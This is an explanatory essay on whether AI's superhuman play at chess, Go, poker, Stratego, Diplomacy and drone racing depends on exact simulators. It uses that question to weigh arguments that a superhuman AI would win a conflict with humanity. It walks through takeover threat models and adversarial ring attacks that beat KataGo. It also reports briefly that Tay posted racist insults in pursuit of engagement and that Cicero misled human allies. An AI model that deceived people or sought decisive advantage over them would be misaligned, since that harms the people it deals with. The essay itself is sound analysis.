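# Does superhuman game play depend on perfect simulators, fixed rules and clear rewards?

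## What does the argument claim, and who makes it?

Board games have given artificial intelligence (AI) some of its clearest victories over people. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Both programs drew on human play. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) recounts how AlphaGo Zero learned without it in 2017. The program started with the rules of Go and random moves, played against itself, and then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. The next program, AlphaZero, taught itself chess and the Japanese game shogi as well.

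*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives the chess engine Stockfish a rating of 3,700, against a human record of 2,882. On the Elo scale that chess players use, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw a half. Stockfish's lead of 818 points gives it an expected score of about 0.99. That figure is theoretical, since engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, but nobody expects a human to win a match.

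Several writers on the dangers of AI argue that this lead in board games could extend to the real world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing in TIME in March 2023, compared humanity facing a hostile superhuman AI to "a 10-year-old trying to play chess against Stockfish 15". *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, says that Stockfish vastly outmatches people at chess and that people can likewise expect to be "outmatched in the world at large" once AI can compete there at all. MIRI also quotes Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook: "The world is a larger chess board". The Stockfish essay is more cautious. It argues that the engine wins even though it does not understand every position better than every human, and that an AI with comparable gaps could still win "a fight for control of the future".

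Neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI rests the whole case on games. Yudkowsky's other metaphors are the 11th century fighting the 21st and *Australopithecus* fighting *Homo sapiens*, and neither involves a simulator. MIRI expects AI to win a conflict mainly because of technology. A population of brilliant researchers thinking 10,000 times faster than people would get through about two centuries of thought every week. Rejecting the chess comparison doesn't answer that argument.

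The objection to the chess comparison concerns how the programs became so good, and it needs a few definitions.

### What a game is

A game in the mathematical sense has players, a set of possible situations, a list of actions open to the players in each situation, rules that determine what follows from each action, and a reward for each player at the end. In noughts and crosses, for example, a situation is the grid with its marks, plus whose turn it is, and an action is choosing an empty square. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds a nought or a cross, so there are at most 3^9 = 19,683 arrangements, most of which cannot arise in legal play.

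The rules define a "transition function" T, which takes a situation s and an action a and returns the next situation, s′ = T(s, a). Placing a cross in the centre of an empty grid always produces a grid with one cross in the centre and noughts to move. Play stops when somebody has three in a row or the grid is full. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. The game is zero-sum because one side's gain is the other side's loss.

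A simulator is a program that computes T. Given a situation and an action, it returns what happens next. It is exact if it always agrees with the real game. A beginner could write an exact simulator of noughts and crosses in an afternoon. Chess and Go take longer, but their simulators are exact too, because people created these games by laying down rules, and a program that follows the rules leaves nothing out. Nobody laid down rules for the weather or a civil war, so a simulator of either could leave out something that matters.

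The reward is the number that a learning system tries to maximise. AlphaZero's reward was the +1, 0 or −1 described above. Outside games, choosing the number is harder, and a poor choice does damage. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, gave Quanta Magazine the example of Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in March 2016 with the objective of engaging people. According to Domingos, racist insults turned out to be the best way to do that. Microsoft withdrew the bot in less than a day.

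Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, making actions that led to higher reward more likely. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, the system plays against a copy or an earlier version of itself, so its opponent improves as it does and it never runs out of games. Ilya Sutskever, then research director of the AI company OpenAI, told Quanta that whenever you discover some small thing, "your opponent immediately uses it against you".

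When no exact simulator is available, a system may instead use a world model, which is a model of how the environment responds to actions, either learned from data or written by an AI. The world model is a substitute for the real T and can be wrong.

### Three jobs for a simulator

Game-playing programs use their simulators for learning, for planning and for checking the result, and arguments about simulators often run these jobs together.

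Game-playing programs use a simulator for learning, planning and checking. They learn by playing millions of practice games in it. To plan a move, they try out continuations on a simulated board, a procedure called tree search. After training, the simulator also makes it possible to check how good the system is. DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero by having it play its predecessor a hundred times, but a government could not fight the same war repeatedly to test an AI strategist that seemed brilliant.

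An imperfect simulator can do one of these jobs and fail at another. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms at Berkeley, told Quanta that simulations gave an arm enough basic physics to begin learning. The simulations missed the details of contact between surfaces, so the arm still needed real-world practice to screw on a bottle cap. Bridge engineers check a design against its expected loads before construction, without an exact simulator of the river, the traffic or future weather. The lack of an exact simulator of war is therefore a serious obstacle to training by self-play, but it is less clearly fatal to planning, which people do all the time with rough mental models.

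### The simulator objection, step by step

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the objection runs as follows.

1. AI systems became superhuman at chess, Go and similar games by practising in exact simulators, under fixed rules and with a clear reward.
2. They would not have become superhuman without those conditions.
3. Real conflict lacks those conditions. No program reliably returns what an enemy government will do next, the parties can change the rules, and they may not agree on what counts as winning.
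4. Therefore, superhuman game play is poor evidence of how a superhuman AI would fare in real conflict.

The opening premise is historical, and nobody disputes it for AlphaZero. The argument also claims that the conditions were necessary. AlphaZero's success shows that an exact simulator, fixed rules and a clear reward were enough, given the computing power, but it does not show that an AI needs all of them. The claim about real conflict is partly a matter of degree, since armies run wargames (exercises in which people make decisions for each side in a simulated conflict) and some goals in war are clear enough.

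Line 4 states the weak conclusion, which is only about evidence. Someone who accepts it should go back to whatever they would have believed about AI and war if no computer had ever learned chess. Some people will still be quite worried, for MIRI's technological reasons or others.

The argument also has a strong conclusion, that a superhuman AI would gain no decisive edge in conflict. This is a claim about the world, and the four lines above do not support it. It needs a further premise, either that an AI has no other way to acquire such an edge or that there is no large edge for anyone to acquire. It also depends on the opponent, since an AI might have a decisive edge over people working alone but not over people with good AI tools.

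### Who has made the objection

The remarks in Quanta in 2018 are an early and clear version of the argument. Finn observed that all the famous results came from "settings where you can perfectly simulate the world". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, wrote that there is a huge difference between "a true perfect model of the environment and a ...", especially when reality is complex. Domingos doubted that the ideas in AlphaZero would generalise readily, because games are "a very, very unusual thing". All three were discussing how widely a set of methods applies, with robots, driving and medicine as the examples. None made a claim about war, and their remarks support at most the weak conclusion.

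In 2022, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman went much further in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, where they explain why practice in the real world is so much less productive than practice at chess. Suppose a system receives its reward only after H steps, and each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward is then (1 − p)^H, which shrinks exponentially as H grows. If p is 1 per cent, the system gets through 50 steps about 61 per cent of the time, but gets through 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts.

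This problem is easier in chess for two reasons. Each position has few legal moves, and a program can "reset" the game, which nobody can do with a real invasion. The program can try a move, see where it leads, then return to the same position and try another.

Barak and Edelman use this, along with the unpredictability of events over long periods, to reach something close to the strong conclusion. They argue that an AI that made its own long-term plans would probably have no significant advantage over humans helped by AI systems with short-term goals. Their test case is a contest between two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. They present the view as more likely true than false. Part of its background is out of date. They wrote that reinforcement learning had seen very limited success outside games and other simple settings, but companies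 now use it in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Games are still treated as the model case. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, an interview from May 2026, introduces AlphaGo as "the cleanest worked example of the primitives of intelligence", meaning search, learning from experience and self-play.

Other essays use chess itself to argue about the strong conclusion. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* says its author would bet their life savings on AlphaZero against all the world's grandmasters working together, but it concludes from chess that "superintelligence is not omnipotence". *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* argues that vastly better solutions to people's problems do not exist, so people have not missed them for lack of intelligence. It also argues that luck or a small asymmetry is often enough for an ordinary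 person to beat a superior mind, and gives the example of a chess superintelligence that has only its king and pawns.

The Stockfish essay reports that in November 2020 the engine Komodo beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura after starting two pawns down. The examples suggest that better play makes up for a modest shortage of material but not a huge one. How many resources an AI would have at the start of a conflict is a separate question from how well it would use them.

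Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the most concrete example of the objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AlphaZero with self-driving cars, which they say developed through a similar loop. Better technology let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the technology. This process took more than two decades for the cars, compared with a few hours for AlphaZero. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to safety. A car's mistakes can kill people, while mistakes in simulated chess are harmless, so developers could expand each round of road testing only slightly beyond the last.

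The comparison is good evidence that learning slows down when mistakes have serious consequences and simulation is poor. It is weaker evidence for the strong conclusion, because the cars did improve. Driving is also easier than war in one respect, since other road users are mostly trying not to collide with you. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute explicitly leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. The essay's closest claim to the strong conclusion is a prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

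Replies to the objection take two main forms. The first is that an AI can build a world model of war or politics and practise or plan inside it, even though nobody will give it an exact simulator. This reply directly addresses Bengio's contrast between a true model and a learned one, and whether it succeeds depends on how good the learned model has to be.

The other line of argument is that a system with enough general reasoning ability would need little practice. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes this reply to the self-driving passage. Teenagers learn to drive within months, with only occasional practice, and the quickest drive tolerably after as little as ten hours. The essay attributes the two decades spent developing self-driving cars to poor data efficiency, or how much a learner gets from each example, and argues that there is no reason AI should stay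 worse at this than people. But teenagers have already spent about sixteen years seeing, moving around and predicting what other people will do, so the reply depends on how much an AI could apply to a conflict from what it had learned elsewhere.

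## How did self-play turn an exact simulator into superhuman skill?

Self-play is almost as old as AI research. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that learned partly by playing an "alpha" side against a "beta" side. In the 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, trained a backgammon program against itself, and it reached expert level with strategies that Quanta Magazine describes as unorthodox but effective. Go took much longer to master, and two early self-play programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, never got beyond weak amateur play.

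The designers of most older programs chose by hand which features of a position mattered, and some also set the values of the pieces. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how AlphaGo Zero learned without this help. Its designers gave it the rules, a way of scoring finished games, and the shape and symmetries of the board. They also put tree search inside the training loop, so that the program learned from its own lookahead as well as from wins and losses.

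### The training loop

AlphaZero, the more general successor, has two main parts. One is a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable parameters, written θ. Given a position s, the network returns a probability for each move and a value v between −1 and +1, which estimates the final result for the player to move. The other part is a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which uses the network and the exact rules to look ahead. Training repeats four steps:

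1. From the current position, the search explores possible continuations and produces an improved set of move probabilities, π.
2. The program picks a move using π, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends.
3. The rules give the result z, which is the reward of +1, 0 or −1.
4. The training program adjusts θ so that, in positions from the game, the network's move probabilities come closer to π and its value comes closer to z.

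The parameters start out random, so the first games are nonsense.

The search in step 1 keeps three numbers for each move a in each position s that it has explored. N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried the move, Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that followed, and P(s, a) is the network's original probability. Each simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree, always taking the move with the highest value of

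Q(s, a) + k · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

The sum covers all moves b available in that position, and k is a constant. This rule is called PUCT. Its first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as N(s, a) grows.

When the walk reaches a new position, the network estimates its value. If the game has ended there, the search uses the true result under the rules instead. It then updates the averages along the path with this value, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves, and starts another simulation from the beginning.

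A small example shows how the search can correct the network. White can play A, a tempting capture, or B, a quiet move. The network gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. In this example, k is 1, untried moves have a Q of 0, and ties go to the move with the higher probability.

| Simulation | PUCT score of A | PUCT score of B | Move tried | Value for White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | +0.3 (network) |
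| 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | A | −1 (checkmate) |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.28 | B | +0.2 (network) |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.37 | B | +0.1 (network) |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.28 | B | +0.3 (network) |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.31 | B | +0.2 (network) |

In simulation 2, A scores 0.3 + 0.8 × √1 / (1 + 1) = 0.70, so the search follows A again and goes one move deeper, where Black's reply is checkmate. The average for A falls to (0.3 − 1)/2 = −0.35, so the search switches to B. After six simulations, it has tried A twice and B four times. Setting π in proportion to these counts gives A 1/3 and B 2/3, compared with the network's original 0.8 and 0.2.

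Training then reduces a loss, a measure of the network's error:

(z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖².

Here p_a is the network's probability for move a. The last term discourages very large parameters. Suppose White wins the game and the network had valued the original position at v = 0.1. The value term is then (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The move term is about 1.15, and it would fall to 0.64 if the network's probabilities matched π exactly. A network with a lower loss gives the next search better initial guesses, and that search produces better targets.

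AlphaGo Zero still relied heavily on lookahead after training. When Silver and colleagues tested its network without search, playing only its most probable move, it reached an Elo rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full program. At that gap, the network alone would be expected to win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The network had learned from searches that used the simulator, so even the lower rating depended partly on the simulator.

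### The scale of training

The training figures for AlphaZero come from two versions of the same work. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) gives the number of games. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), published in *Science* a year later, reports a much longer training run for Go.

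| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games, 2017 version | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time, 2017 version | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Training time, 2018 version | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |

Training took only hours because it ran on so much hardware. Both versions used 5,000 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks, to play the games. Another 64 newer TPUs trained the networks in 2017, and 16 did so in 2018. During training, the search ran 800 simulations for every move.

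According to DeepMind (2018), AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after 4 hours of training, the shogi program Elmo after 2, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol after 30. In the *Science* match against Stockfish it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, a score of 57 per cent, or a lead of only about 50 Elo points. Stockfish then judged positions with a hand-written formula and searched about 60 million positions per second, against AlphaZero's 60,000. So chess programs were already superhuman without self-play, though they depended on exact rules and deep search. Self-play removed the need for human chess knowledge.

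After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. It ran on one machine with 4 TPUs, while its opponent used 48. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. That network predicted human experts' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours.

### What each condition contributed

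Fast simulated games supplied the training data. AlphaZero's chess run produced about 1,400 games per second, and a person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play as many games as the whole run.

Because AlphaZero's simulator was exact, it added no errors as the search looked further ahead. A search that looks 20 moves ahead applies the simulator 20 times in a row. If each step were right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, the whole line would be right only about 36 per cent of the time. The search would also tend to choose lines that the errors made look better than they were. DeepMind's later program MuZero planned well with a model it had learned, so planning does not require a perfect simulator.

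Resetting the simulator let the program compare actions from the same position. In the worked example, the search followed one line until it was checkmated, then went back to try B. AlphaZero returned to the current position 800 times before each move in training.

The clear result gave every game a correct label, though training could still have worked with some wrong labels. If a referee reversed the result in a random 10 per cent of games, the average signal would shrink by a fifth, and the program would need roughly 1.6 times as many games to learn as much. A referee who consistently favoured one style of play would do more harm, because the program would only learn that style more thoroughly from extra games.

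Even Go's scoring rules needed a small change for self-play. Human players usually stop when they agree who owns which territory, and the usual rules are not well defined if a game stops before the boundaries are settled. DeepMind therefore trained its programs with Tromp-Taylor scoring, a variant that a computer can apply to any final board.

### A reward that comes at the end

A board game's result is clear but comes late, so Barak and Edelman's argument about dead ends applies here too. If a beginner at chess had to find 40 good moves in a row to beat a perfect opponent, with an even chance of finding each one, the beginner would win with probability (1/2)^40, or about once in 1.1 trillion games. At that rate, AlphaZero's 44 million games would almost certainly not include a win, and a learner that loses every game can't tell from the results which moves were better.

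Self-play avoids this because the opponent is equally bad. A blunder need not be fatal when the other side will probably blunder too, and games stay close throughout training. Without draws, each side wins about half the time, so the result carries one bit of information, the maximum for a win-or-lose result. If the learner won only one game in a thousand, each result would carry about 0.011 bits on average, and it would take nearly 90 games to supply as much information as one game between equals.

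Tree search also helps, because it gives the network move probabilities (π) to learn from at every move, whereas each game provides only one final result (z). Neither self-play nor tree search shortens a real conflict, and a government cannot choose to face only opponents as inexperienced as itself.

### Positions that self-play rarely visits

Go has about 10^172 possible positions. If AlphaZero's 21 million games of Go lasted 200 moves each, they contained about 4 billion positions, so the network had to generalise from a tiny sample. DeepMind varied the sample by adding random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search. But the same player played both sides of every game, so the training data would contain few examples of any kind of position that player seldom steered towards.

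*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) exposed a serious weakness in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which had learned through self-play in the style of AlphaZero. The researchers trained an adversary in games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using only the adversary's own moves as training data. During its tree search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but could not inspect its parameters. A new adversary would have lost every game to the full program, so they started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and raised the difficulty as it began to win.

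The first adversary was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, so that the game ended with two passes in a row while the adversary was ahead under Tromp-Taylor scoring. This arguably exploited a loophole in the scoring more than a failure to understand Go. When Wang and colleagues forbade early passes, the adversary lost all of its 1,000 games.

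The second adversary exposed a real weakness. It led KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured the group. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search, and 95.7 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a level at which KataGo is far stronger than any human. Against the unpatched version, it still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. KataGo's network typically put its chance of victory above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

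The adversary is a poor Go player that human amateurs can beat, but people can copy its strategy. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of games by hand against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. This stopped the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further and got its win rate back up to 47 per cent when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

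Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and tried two of their own. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the type KataGo uses. They found a ring attack that worked against every defence.

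| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Win rate of new ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the attack on the December 2023 network won only 27 per cent of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. Another attack on the nine-round version won 81 per cent at 512 positions per move but 4 per cent at 4,096. All the defended programs were still easier to fool than an ordinary human player, who can learn to spot the danger from a short explanation.

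Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weaknesses, since playing an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots does little to push a program to explore. They reached this view mainly by ruling out the network type, so the explanation is plausible but not demonstrated. Experiments in much smaller games suggest that how exploitable self-play leaves a program depends on the game. *GARIP* (2026) measures how well a newly trained opponent does against a fixed self-play program. In a simple coin-collecting game, plain self-play was much easier to exploit than methods that tie the learner to a moving reference strategy. In a board game where strategies do not beat one another in a circle, as they do in rock-paper-scissors, plain self-play was the hardest method to exploit, and the new opponent won only a quarter of its games. Methods developed for poker, Stratego and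 StarCraft may also leave fewer weaknesses.

KataGo had an exact simulator, fixed rules and a clear reward, and still lost to an opponent that amateurs can beat. Anyone who infers from superhuman game play that a superhuman AI would be unbeatable in war has to explain why it would not have similar weaknesses. This weakness was not easy to find. KataGo had been public since 2019, with professionals among its users, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it before them. They found it by playing huge numbers of games, in an exact simulator, against a copy of KataGo that could not learn from its defeats. People in conflict with an AI might have no copy to practise on, but access to a similar system could be enough, because human players have since used the ring attack to beat several other leading Go programs.

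## Which features of simple games has AI learned to do without?

Chess and Go are simple in several ways besides having exact simulators. Two players take turns, both see the whole board, and neither gains by talking to the other. War has none of these features. Since 2017, researchers have built strong AI players for games that lack one or more of them, and have also begun working on physical contests, which nobody can simulate exactly.

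### Hidden information

The value of a chess position depends only on what can happen next. Poker is harder. Suppose Ann and Ben are playing for a pot of £100. Ann holds either a winning hand or a losing one, with equal chances, and Ben can't tell which. Ann may bet another £100, in which case Ben must match it or give up the pot. If Ann bets only with winning hands, Ben always folds, and Ann makes £50 on average. If Ann always bets, Ben always calls, and Ann again makes £50. Her best plan is to bet with every winning hand and half of the losing ones, which earns £75 on average whatever Ben does. The value of a bluff therefore depends on how Ann would have played the cards she does not hold.

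Ann's plan is one half of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game that treats both sides equally, an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average against any opponent. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues point out in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that certain self-play methods will reach an equilibrium given enough computing power. Simpler kinds of self-play can cycle through strategies without reaching one. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that plays too much rock teaches its copy to play paper, which teaches the learner to play scissors, and so on.

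Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, avoided this with a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. After a practice hand, the program works out how much more each alternative action would have earned, and adds the difference to a running total for that action, its regret R(a). The next time it faces the same decision, it chooses action a with probability

p(a) = max(R(a), 0) / Σ_b max(R(b), 0).

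If calling has a regret of 30, raising 10 and folding −5, the program calls three times in four and raises once in four. The average of its strategies over training approaches an equilibrium. In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player Texas hold'em against four leading professionals. It won about 15 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), a superhuman result. The method still needs exact rules, because the program has to calculate what a different action would have led to with the same cards.

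The strongest poker methods also have to track every hand a player might hold, and Texas hold'em has only 1,326. In Stratego, a board wargame, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and the opponent learns a piece's rank only when it fights. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) put the number of possible arrangements above 10^33, far too many for the poker methods to track.

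DeepMind's DeepNash plays Stratego without search. It learned an approximate equilibrium by self-play alone. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that it plays at the level of a human expert, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it ranked third on the Gravon games site.

Sokota and colleagues brought search back in Ataraxos. They began training with large changes to the strategy and a strong pull towards random play, then reduced both together, which stopped the strategy from cycling. They also trained a belief network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player has seen. Before each move, Ataraxos draws possible arrangements from this network, plays the candidate moves forward on those boards, and raises the probability of the moves that did well. In the 2025 match against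 Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, it ran 1,000 such playouts per move, each 40 moves deep, in a little over a second.

Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. It then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship. Training took 163 million games, about a thirtieth of DeepNash's total, and cost a few thousand dollars.

Niemeijer had three weeks to look for a weakness and knew that the program would not adapt, so this was a fairly demanding test, though much less demanding than the attack on KataGo. Ataraxos also relied on a simulator that played millions of moves a second and could restart from any position. Sokota and colleagues recommend their approach for problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

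### Acting at the same time

When both sides act at once, the next situation depends on two actions, s′ = T(s, a₁, a₂), and neither player knows the other's choice in advance. Video games also require many quick decisions. OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, made a decision every fourth frame, or about 20,000 in a 45-minute game. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0, and then won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 games against the public. The matches allowed only 17 of the game's 100-plus characters. Winning was too distant a reward in games this long, so OpenAI added smaller rewards for things like collecting gold.

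DeepMind's AlphaStar learned StarCraft II, a war game in which players build bases and armies on a map they can only partly see. It first learned by imitating recorded human games, then played in a league where some agents were trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. Ordinary self-play can miss such weaknesses, and the league partly fixed this problem. In 2019 AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of rated human players, which is very strong but not superhuman.

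*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained without human games, and with only wins and losses as the reward, to play Generals.io, a smaller real-time war game with hidden information. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also finished first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month run on the public ladder. The simulator can produce more than 40 million frames a second on a single processor.

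### More than two players

With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects a player from losing in the long run, since the others can gang up on them. Pluribus, a successor to Libratus, still beat professionals at six-player Texas hold'em in 2019. Over 10,000 hands against five of them at a time, it won about five big blinds per 100 hands. It learned by self-play, without human data.

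Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that this worked because poker offers few opportunities to cooperate. A Dota 2 match has ten players, but they form two teams whose members share all their information, so in theory it amounts to a two-player game. We can infer little from either result about contests in which players choose their allies.

### Cicero and the problem of allies

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, as the European powers of the early twentieth century, move armies and fleets over a map. A player who controls a majority of the supply centres wins. Each turn, players first talk privately in pairs, then all issue their orders at once. One player's unit can support another player's attack, so allies are useful, but players can break their promises.

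Self-play can fail when a program must cooperate with people, however long it trains. Suppose two copies of a program learn to drive by practising only with each other. They earn the same reward whether both keep left or both keep right, so they may settle on the left. They would then crash when they met people who drive on the right, and more practice with each other would not help. An eccentric style does no harm in Go, where a player does not need the opponent's cooperation, but a Diplomacy player whose conduct makes no sense to others will have trouble finding allies.

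Meta's self-play program DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports that in the seven-player game it did poorly with agents other than itself. That game was "no-press" Diplomacy, which has no conversation. Language makes the problem worse, since programs that learn to talk only to each other tend to invent codes that people cannot read.

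Meta's answer was Cicero, which it tested in 2022. Bakhtin and colleagues started from 125,261 games that people had played on the site webDiplomacy, about 40,000 of them with messages. They trained a network to predict what a human player would do in a given situation, after a given conversation. Call its probability for an action τ(a). Imitation alone would have copied people's mistakes and was easily misled by chance patterns in the data, so they combined it with planning. Their algorithm, piKL, assumes that each player i chooses a strategy π_i to maximise

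U_i = u_i(π) − λ · D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i).

Here u_i is the expected value of the outcome for that player. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the strategy departs from the human one and is zero if they are the same. λ sets how heavily that departure is penalized. If the other players' strategies stay fixed and action a has expected value Q(a), the best choice is to play a with probability proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

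Suppose a player can support an ally, worth 0.2, or attack the ally, worth 0.3, and people in this situation attack 10 per cent of the time. The formula gives an 11 per cent chance of an attack when λ = 1, 23 per cent when λ = 0.1 and 94 per cent when λ = 0.02. The value of each player's moves depends on what the others will do, so piKL repeats the calculation for every player and averages the results until they settle. Cicero used a smaller λ for its own moves than for its predictions of other players, so it predicted that they would play much like people, while its own moves could depart further from human play.

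Cicero also trained by self-play, with the same penalty for unusual behaviour. These practice games contained no conversations, because simulating them would have taken an enormous amount of computation. Bakhtin and colleagues relied instead on the human records, which already reflected how conversations change people's moves. Cicero thus had an exact simulator for the board, but only a record of what people had done for the conversations.

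A language model wrote the messages. Before each one, the planner gave the model an "intent", which listed Cicero's planned moves and the moves the message should encourage the other player to make. Experts judged 87 per cent of the resulting messages consistent with the state of the game, compared with 62 per cent for a version given neither the board nor an intent. Filters then removed many of the messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or revealed too much.

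Cicero used other players' replies in its planning. In one test position, Cicero, playing France, had offered to end a fight with England. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an English withdrawal 85 per cent of the time and pulled its own fleet back. When England replied with hostility, Cicero put the chance of an English attack at about 90 per cent and kept its armies on the coast.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents. An equal split among the seven players in a game would give each 14.3 per cent. Cicero ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 entrants. These results put it at the level of a strong human player,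 below the level AlphaZero reached in chess.

The league suited Cicero in some ways. Negotiations lasted only five minutes a turn, which left little time for detailed plans or for noticing odd messages. Meta did not tell the opponents during the games that one player was an AI, so nobody set out to exploit it as one. Cicero considered its messages only in terms of the current turn's moves, and could not plan for how a lie might damage a relationship later. Even so, it won territory through agreements with people who were free to break them.

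### Drones, table tennis and fighter jets

Physical contests do not allow practice in "an exact replica of the testing conditions", as Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) put it in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*. The equations for a racing drone leave out some of the turbulence around its propellers, and a program trained only on those equations flies a real drone badly.

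Kaufmann and colleagues corrected the equations for their drone, Swift, in four steps:

1. They trained a control network in an ordinary physics simulator, rewarding progress towards the next gate and keeping that gate in view.
2. They flew the real drone around the track while external cameras measured its exact position.
3. They compared these measurements with the simulator's predictions and with the drone's own estimates of its position, and fitted models of both kinds of error.
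4. They added the error models to the simulator and continued training there.

The equations predict T̂(s, a), the error model predicts a further change r(s, a), and the corrected simulator returns T̂(s, a) + r(s, a). A small amount of flight data was enough, largely because the equations were already nearly right and the drone made similar errors at the same points on the track. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time by half a second. Eight of its ten losses involved collisions, half of them with the opponent's drone, whose position Swift could not take into account.

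In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) did without the external cameras. They randomly varied the simulated drone's properties during training, most of them by 40 or 50 per cent, so that the network learned to fly a range of drones that probably included the real one. They also corrected the camera's alignment after crashes and repairs by comparing where the gates appeared in its images with where they should have appeared. In April 2025 their drone won a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi against three world-champion pilots. None of the pilots recorded a finishing time against it, and the drone did not record one in the final.

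Their simulator predicted completion times well but was poor at predicting crashes, because it did not model the vision errors that caused some of the real crashes. A team that relied on it to choose between a fast network and a safe one could have chosen wrongly.

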